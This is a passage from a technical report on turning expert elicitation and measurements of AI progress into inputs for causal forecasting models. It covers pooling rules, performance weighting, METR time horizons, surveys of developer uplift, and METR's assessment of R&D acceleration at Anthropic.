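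In SHELF, the group tries to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can keep their personal opinions, which makes agreement easier. But SHELF is the most vulnerable of the four methods to a persuasive speaker, because the experts do not return to private estimates at the end. The classical model is the only one that checks overconfidence against facts, but it needs good test questions and a skilled analyst. Hanea and Nane describe it as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

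For most inputs to a causal model of AI scenarios, a sensible default is to have experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. This lets them learn from each other's arguments while preserving any disagreement that remains.

### The MIT Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method on a large scale. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and 214 completed every round. Experts estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

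For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Between rounds, the experts received charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments. The questionnaire came back with their earlier answers filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

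The panel's average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

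MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Few causal links in a model can use these percentages directly. The top level combines a million deaths with a $100 billion loss, so a model of deaths cannot use the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. A $50 billion loss fits no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion.

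The percentages are also averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A mean of about 21% could come from a panel in which everybody said 21%, or from one in which a quarter said 70% and the rest said 5%. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the mean and doesn't show how widely the individual answers varied. The team published its data, so a modeller can examine those answers directly.

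A modeller also cannot combine the 24 risks as if they were separate, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the experts never estimated that probability.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel probably leans towards concern, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. The study is better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously than of how often catastrophes will happen.

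### From three quantiles to a distribution

A simulation draws thousands of values from a distribution, but an expert supplies only a few points on it. For the expert who gave 2.5, 5 and 10 months as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of *d*, the upper value is twice the median and the lower value is half of it. This pattern suits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution.

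The centre of the bell curve is the logarithm of the median, ln 5 = 1.609. On any bell curve the 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so

standard deviation = (ln 10 − ln 5) / 1.645 = 0.421

The curve now passes through all three answers and gives every value between them. For example, it implies a 30% chance that *d* is below 4 months. The interviewer should read implied values like this one back to the expert, who may reject them.

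The three answers say nothing about the shape of the curve above 10 months, where 5% of the probability lies. In the classical model, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes it, the analyst spreads the probability evenly between quantiles and cuts the distribution off 10% beyond the range of all the answers. For this one expert, the cut-off would be 10.75 months. A lognormal has no upper limit. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, fitted to the logarithms, has a much heavier tail, meaning that it gives more probability to extreme values. All three curves match the expert's answers exactly:

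| Shape of the curve | 99% quantile of *d* | 99.9% quantile of *d* | Wait for an Automated Coder at the 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread with a cut-off | 10.6 months | 10.7 months | 3.8 years |
| Lognormal | 13.3 months | 18.4 months | 6.5 years |
| Student's t on the logarithms | 19 months | 101 months | 36 years |

The last column keeps the other two inputs at their medians. The choice hardly matters if the model's user wants only the most likely date, but the software's default setting may determine a conclusion that depends on a rare long delay. In that case, the modeller should ask the expert directly for the chance that *d* exceeds, say, 20 months.

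Experts' answers rarely fit a standard curve exactly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which are 13, 24 and 39 years from 2026. No lognormal distribution passes through all three points. A compromise lognormal with the same median puts the 25% and 75% points at about 2040 and 2068, but it also leaves 8% of the probability after 2100, which the condition rules out. The modeller has to truncate the curve at 2100 and then multiply by the probability of the condition. The median expert put that probability at 80%, so the unconditional chance of arrival by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

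### Two ways to average probabilities

Suppose three experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic average is the simplest way to pool them:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 3 = 20%

The alternative works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Take the logarithm of each expert's odds, average the logarithms, and convert the result back into a probability:

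L = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The three log-odds are −4.60, −2.20 and 0. Their average is −2.26, which converts back to 9.4%.

Averaging expert answers of 1%, 10% and 50% as probabilities gives about twice the result of averaging them in log-odds, because the two scales space the answers differently. As probabilities, 1% and 10% are close together and 50% is far away, so the highest answer pulls the average up. In log-odds, 10% is almost halfway between 1% and 50%, so the pooled answer is close to 10%.

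The arithmetic average is suitable when one expert is right and nobody knows which. If each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Averaging log-odds is suitable when the experts weigh different pieces of evidence about the same question, each of which shifts the odds by some factor. It is also very sensitive to small probabilities. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the log-odds average falls from 9.4% to 2.2%, while the arithmetic average stays at about 20%. An expert who says exactly zero makes the log-odds average zero, whatever the others say. Averaging log-odds is therefore a poor choice if experts write "0.01%" when they mean "very unlikely".

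The main advantage of averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether the modeller pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Suppose the experts all learn of an incident that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each expert's odds triple. Averaging log-odds gives a pooled probability of 24% in either order. The arithmetic average gives 43% if the modeller pools first and 34% if the experts update first.

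In event trees, the arithmetic average has the advantage of preserving totals on which the experts agree. Suppose a catastrophe can happen by route A or route B but not both. One expert gives them 1% and 30%, and another gives them 30% and 1%, so both put the total at 31%. Arithmetic averaging gives 15.5% for each route, which adds up to 31%. Log-odds averaging gives 6.2% for each, or about 12% in total, far below either expert's total. The arithmetic average is therefore safer for a model with many branches, while log-odds averaging is better justified for a single yes-or-no question on which well-informed experts hold different evidence. If the choice changes the conclusion, the modeller should report both results.

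Analysts can also average whole distributions arithmetically. A simulation does this by picking an expert at random for each run and drawing a value from that expert's distribution. Many people average the experts' quantiles instead, which is easier but gives a different result. Suppose one expert's 90% range for *d* is 2 to 4.5 months and another's is 8 to 18. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 11.25 months, which is narrower than the second expert's range and excludes the first expert's entirely. The average of the two distributions has a 90% range of about 2.2 to 16.5 months. Colson and Cooke report that averaged quantiles failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies.

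*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) reviews pooling methods, including Bayesian rules that treat experts' answers as data. These rules require a prior and a likelihood, and both choices affect the pooled answer.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The rules so far give everyone an equal say. In the classical model, each expert's weight is the product of two scores:

weight = calibration × informativeness

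Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off receive no weight. The analyst calculates both scores from test questions, usually about ten, whose answers the experts do not know.

Calibration measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *sₖ* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, *pₖ* is the share that should have, and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

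T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of T at least this large. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose the true answers to ten questions are spread across expert A's four intervals with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then T is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. Expert B is overconfident and has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside B's 90% ranges. B's T is 15 and the score is 0.0018.

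Informativeness rewards narrow distributions. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole range of plausible values:

informativeness = average over questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here *rₖ* is the share of that range that interval *k* covers. If B's answers were twice as informative as A's, A would still receive about 230 times B's weight. Narrow ranges therefore cannot make up for poor calibration, but among similarly calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges receive more weight.

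There is some evidence that these scores measure real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that when Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical institute with their students, the teachers scored significantly better on both measures for technical questions. Performance weights also beat equal weights in nearly every early comparison, but the same paper criticizes those comparisons for using the classical model's own scoring formula on the same questions that had set the weights.

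Colson and Cooke addressed the second problem by using 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the pooled forecast. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. However, they still used the classical model's own scoring formula, and Cooke was assessing his own method. Performance weighting also scored higher because its distributions were narrower. On the held-back questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. That is a bad trade for a risk model if the dangerous values lie in the tails.

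Calleo tested the method with simulated experts and a different scoring rule. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual procedure chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions. It improved little or not at all on equal weights, because it put almost all the weight on one or two experts. A modeller who uses performance weights should probably leave out the cut-off.

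### The shortage of test questions about AI

For AI scenarios, the larger obstacle is finding suitable test questions for experts. The questions must come from the same field as the input, the experts must not know the answers, and the answers must be available soon.

Some candidate questions already exist in surveys. Epoch AI describes a survey by AI Digest in which people forecast a year of AI progress. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered topics such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial testing whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks. For the uplift model, an analyst could ask experts to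 predict METR's next measurement of coding speed before METR publishes it.

Such questions test knowledge of the near future, and someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into *U*, the uplift at a milestone that nobody has seen. There are also too few of these questions to measure experts' calibration reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, and who consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated.

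Even those few questions provide less information than their number suggests, because one development can decide the answers to many of them. An expert who failed to foresee reasoning models would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. The classical model treats these as independent mistakes. Calleo studied three panels, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, whose test questions shared causes in this way. By his main estimates, their 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how he models the connections. His corrected scores are fairer to experts who got several questions wrong because they missed one development.

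Equal weights are therefore the better starting point for most AI inputs today. A modeller who has a few good test questions can run the model again with performance weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

### When an average describes nobody's view

Sometimes no weighting of the experts' forecasts helps because the experts belong to camps with different theories of what causes what. METR (2025) found an example in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters gave probabilities for a threefold acceleration of AI progress and for several extreme events, and explained their reasons. They then gave the probabilities again, assuming that AI systems had achieved various results.

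The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with twice the compute and twice as efficient an algorithm has four times the effective compute. Acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The extreme events included a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median answers were:

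| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The first disagreement almost disappears when both groups imagine the same evidence. This suggests that the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would become that good at research, and largely agreed with the other group about what would follow if it did. A causal model could therefore use one pooled estimate for the link from research ability to acceleration, and keep the disagreement in the input for whether AI reaches that ability.

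The disagreement about extreme events is different, because it remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The AI experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it had arrived, and doubted that its effects would be so large because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit them. Part of the disagreement therefore came from how participants understood the question, which a discussion could have exposed. The rest was about the causal link between acceleration and extreme events.

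The pilot was too small to settle who is right. METR treats the numbers as only suggestive, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. But the pilot does show why pooling can mislead. The arithmetic average of 18% and 0.5% is about 9%, and the log-odds average is about 3%. Neither average fits either group's theory of how society would respond to faster AI progress.

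The two experts' disagreement about *d* causes the same problem in the uplift model. Suppose each expert represents a camp, and the camps' median doubling times are 3 and 12 months. When run separately for each camp, the model puts the Automated Coder in September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second. Averaging the medians gives a doubling time of 7.5 months and a date of April 2029. The first camp considers a doubling time that long almost impossible, and the second gives only about a 3% chance that it is 7.5 months or shorter. A company that planned for 2029 would be preparing for a date that neither camp expects.

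When experts fall into two camps, it is better to run the model once for each camp and show both results, as with the AI Impacts survey's separate dates for tasks and occupations. This is worth doing only if the answers form distinct groups and the written reasons also differ between those groups. If opinions are spread evenly from low to high, dividing them into camps would imply a conflict that doesn't exist, and an average is a fair summary.

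A user who wants a single number should still average the results of the separate runs. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and one camp gives each step 90% while the other gives each 10%. The separate runs give 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% for each step and 25% for the catastrophe. The 25% figure is wrong because it treats the steps as unrelated, when a camp that is right about the first step is probably right about the second.

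## Turning measurements of AI into model inputs

Experts disagree about some things that people have measured, such as how fast AI systems improve or how much they speed up programmers. But a modeller usually has to convert these measurements before using them in a causal model.

OpenAI, for example, counts how long its AI agents work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the total rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, each researcher would now do the work of 6.7 people. But agents often fail, and they do some work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The count can't be used to estimate uplift until someone works out how much an agent's day is worth compared with a person's.

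A modeller therefore needs to write down what someone measured, what the model needs, and the assumption that joins the two:

| Measurement | Input it might supply | Assumption that joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that AI systems complete | *d*, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) | (Uplift − 1) grows by a fixed factor whenever task length doubles |
| Developers' speed with and without AI | *u*, present uplift | Outside developers gain as much as staff at a leading AI company |
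| Employees' own estimates of their speed-up | *u* | People can tell how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Growth in the benchmark scores of one company's models | Speed-up of AI research due to AI | Scores track research progress, and the modeller can subtract other causes |
| Agents' success rates on tasks inside an AI company | Length of task that AI can handle at work | Researchers give agents the same mix of tasks each month |

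Suppose a company times 20 engineers with and without AI to estimate the average speed-up. Another 20 engineers would give a slightly different average, but this sampling error shrinks as the company times more people. If the engineers hurry when they use AI because they know what their managers hope to see, the average is biased, and timing more engineers would not fix that. If all the tasks are small bug fixes but the causal model requires the speed-up for coding in general, there is a mismatch, even if the average is accurate for bug fixes. A published confidence interval normally covers only sampling error, so it is often much too narrow for a model input.

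### Task lengths and the choice of fitting window

METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to the length of the task. A simple curve of this kind is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

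An AI system's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that system a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through these two points has *b* = 0.58 and gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90%. The 50% horizon may suit a model of assisted coding, because a programmer who checks every result can make good use of an AI system that fails half the time. It would be a poor input for a scenario in which AI works unsupervised and one failure ruins the project.

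For a forecast, the growth of the horizon matters more than its present value. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same series, which differ only in where the fit begins. The last column below shows what each would mean for the uplift model if (uplift − 1) doubled every time the horizon quadrupled. That relationship is invented, but the model needs one to use the horizon as an input.

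| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 55 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 25 months |

The fit to data from 2024 onward uses fewer AI systems, so it has more sampling error. The fit from 2019 onward includes years of slower progress, so it tends to underestimate the present rate if progress has really sped up. The right window depends on why progress sped up and whether that cause will last, so statistics alone are not enough to choose one.

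*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, offers one such explanation. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part. A modeller who accepts this should let the doubling time lengthen during the run, rather than use the value from one window for all ten years.

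The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI systems passed through the 2-to-30-minute range during the period used to fit the trend, part of the rapid growth came from the scale, and the next tenfold increase will be harder than the trend implies.

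METR has too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons, and in May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on its current set. On the curve above with *b* = 0.58, a system with a true horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 60% of 8-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 64 hours succeeds on 77%. Ten such tasks would give about six successes for the first system and eight for the second, an order that chance could easily reverse. Only much longer tasks would separate the two, and those are expensive to create because it means paying skilled people to attempt them. A modeller should enter a result above 16 hours as "at least 16 hours" rather than as a number with an error bar.

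### Trials and surveys of uplift

Published values of present uplift, *u*, range from below 1 to 12, even though it looks easier to measure because a company only needs to compare work done with AI and without it.

METR's 2025 trial is at the low end. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task they had planned, which avoids the common-cause problem described earlier. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Their actual uplift was about 0.8 and their reported uplift about 1.2, so they overstated it by a factor of roughly 1.5.

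The tools of early 2025 are now far out of date, so the result is no guide to current uplift. The size of the misjudgement may still be useful for assessing how reliable surveys are.

METR's February 2026 update produced the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo used as his lower reference point. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some stayed out of the study or withheld tasks they wanted to use it for. This selection bias can be large. Suppose AI makes developers 1.1 times as fast on tasks that would take a total of 70 hours without it, and three times as fast on tasks that would take a total of 30. All the work then takes 73.6 hours with AI instead of 100, an uplift of 1.36. If the developers keep the second group of tasks out of the study, METR measures 1.1. Recruiting more developers who do the same would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

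METR's figure also comes from people who maintain open-source projects and know their code unusually well, while *u* describes staff at a leading AI company, who have newer models and far larger budgets for running them. Both differences probably make the figure too low for *u*, though nobody has measured by how much.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher numbers. *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. wunan suspects those figures were inflated. The later survey behind Kokotajlo's estimate averaged 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI,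 twice what staff had reported a few months earlier.

The last figure comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in May 2026, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because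 of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The survey could have misled readers in either direction, because engineers who overstate their own speed-up may also fail to notice how close a model is to doing the whole job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked 101 people in the company's research organisation what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who is indifferent between ten colleagues without agents and six colleagues with them values the agents at 10/6, an uplift of about 1.7. This is still an opinion about an imaginary trade, and it is probably too low for coding because it concerns research as a whole. But it is a better question than asking for a multiplier directly, because people have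 more practice judging what a colleague is worth than guessing how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

Entering each figure into the uplift model, with *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20, shows how much depends on the choice:

| Basis for *u* | Uplift | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| METR's February 2026 study, low end | 1.04 | 44 months |
| METR's February 2026 study, high end | 1.2 | 33 months |
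| OpenAI's headcount question | 1.7 | 24 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 months |
| Anthropic's earlier survey | 4 | 13 months |
| Anthropic's October polls | 12 | 4 months |

The figures come from different months, companies and kinds of work, so averaging them would make little sense. For coding at a leading company in August 2026, a central value of 2 seems defensible, with a range that includes both 1.3 and 4. The October polls do not justify a wait of only four months, given how METR says people answered them.

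### Why a constant bias matters less for growth

Surveys that are poor evidence of present uplift can still be useful for estimating its growth. Suppose staff always report *k* times the true value of (uplift − 1). If the uplift they report rises from 6 to 12, the reported value of (uplift − 1) rises from 5 to 11. With *k* = 2, the true value rises from 2.5 to 5.5. Both grow by a factor of 2.2, so both give the same doubling time.

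The same exaggeration does affect the starting point of the forecast. If *u* − 1 is too high by a factor of *k*, the predicted date is too early by

error = d × log₂(k)

With *d* = 5 months, correcting a twofold exaggeration adds 5 months to the wait and correcting a fourfold one adds 10, regardless of the wait's length. An error in *d* is more serious for distant milestones because it multiplies the whole wait. If *d* is 10 months instead of 5, Kokotajlo's wait of 21 months becomes 42.

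The exaggeration cancels exactly only if people exaggerate the excess over 1. If they double the whole uplift instead, answers of 6 and 12 correspond to true values of 3 and 6, and the excess has grown 2.5-fold rather than 2.2-fold. A change in the exaggeration between surveys matters much more than this small difference. If staff overstated the excess twofold in the first survey and threefold in the second, its true growth was only 1.5-fold, and the real doubling time is about twice as long as the survey suggests. Exaggeration could grow like this if a new model excites people, or if they start to use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A company can reduce the problem by asking the same people the same question about the same kinds of work each time.

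*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found that the doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimate of how long people take on each task as exact. Allowing for errors as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would appear shorter than they should, and the error would grow along with the horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which might change the doubling time.

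### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A model of AI progress also needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which no trial of individual developers can provide. METR tried to measure this speedup by examining one company from the inside. Its researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, quotes METR's account of its access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, and the amount of code the company produced. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

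The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had given an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

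METR then went beyond the index and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which leaves out most of the reasons the estimate could be misleading. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate also varies more with the choice of method than the interval suggests.

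METR also listed reasons for doubt in both directions. The AECI consists of tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that understating Anthropic's earlier progress would make the recent growth look larger. But automating more research tasks could speed progress up, and METR saw no obstacle likely to stop it within 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

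To turn METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration into an input, a modeller can divide the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

speed-up due to AI = 2^0.8 = 1.74

This estimate is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. It would be 1.23 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and 2.4 if it were 3. With the original overall acceleration, attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI, rather than 80% of the logarithm of the acceleration, gives 1.8. The method of division therefore matters much less than the uncertainty about the total.

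In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

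thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That is possible, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a modeller should not shift the estimate upward on the strength of it. The 1.9 is a measurement with a published interval. The 2 and the 80% are expert judgements by people who had unusually good access, and a modeller should treat them as such, with METR as one well-informed expert rather than as a dataset.

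METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have known this, so a causal model built only on public documents would have used too slow a pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

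### Competing explanations for the acceleration

The assessment led several forecasters to expect faster progress, but the 1.9 figure supports that conclusion only if its cause will persist. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but several other explanations remain possible.

One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come from adopting the same training method later, with little help from coding agents.

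Some figures from OpenAI fit this reading. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, far from double, even though its researchers also use coding agents heavily. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026.

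A new training method should raise the growth rate once and leave it there, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish these two explanations.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the fitted line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Suppose the earlier rate was 15 points a year. Growth at 1.9 times that rate adds 28.5 points in the first year, and a 4-point jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the rate adds almost the same. In the second year, the model without a jump adds another 28.5 points, but the model with one adds only 24.5 because the jump does not happen again. The modeller cannot tell from the past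 data which forecast is right, and so should run both.

Spending is another possible explanation. According to an essay by Ramez Naam discussed below, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the gain, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This does not contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because money also buys researchers, data and computing power for experiments.

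Spending and AI are not entirely separate causes either. The median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of coding agents a day by October 2026, at list prices, so part of the additional spending goes to AI assistance. If a causal model already has an input for research spending, the speed-up due to AI must exclude whatever that input explains. A modeller who enters 1.74 and then lets spending raise the pace again may count the same gain twice.

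### Task lengths inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer. Ordinary research is less clearly defined, and two companies have begun to publish how well their agents do it. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

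Naam calculated the 80% time horizon of agents at Google and OpenAI, which is the length of task they complete with 80% success. It was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then estimated the time horizons from benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the first figures.

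OpenAI's published data make a rough check possible. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, and drawing the success curve from earlier in this section through each month's pair of points, gives:

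| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

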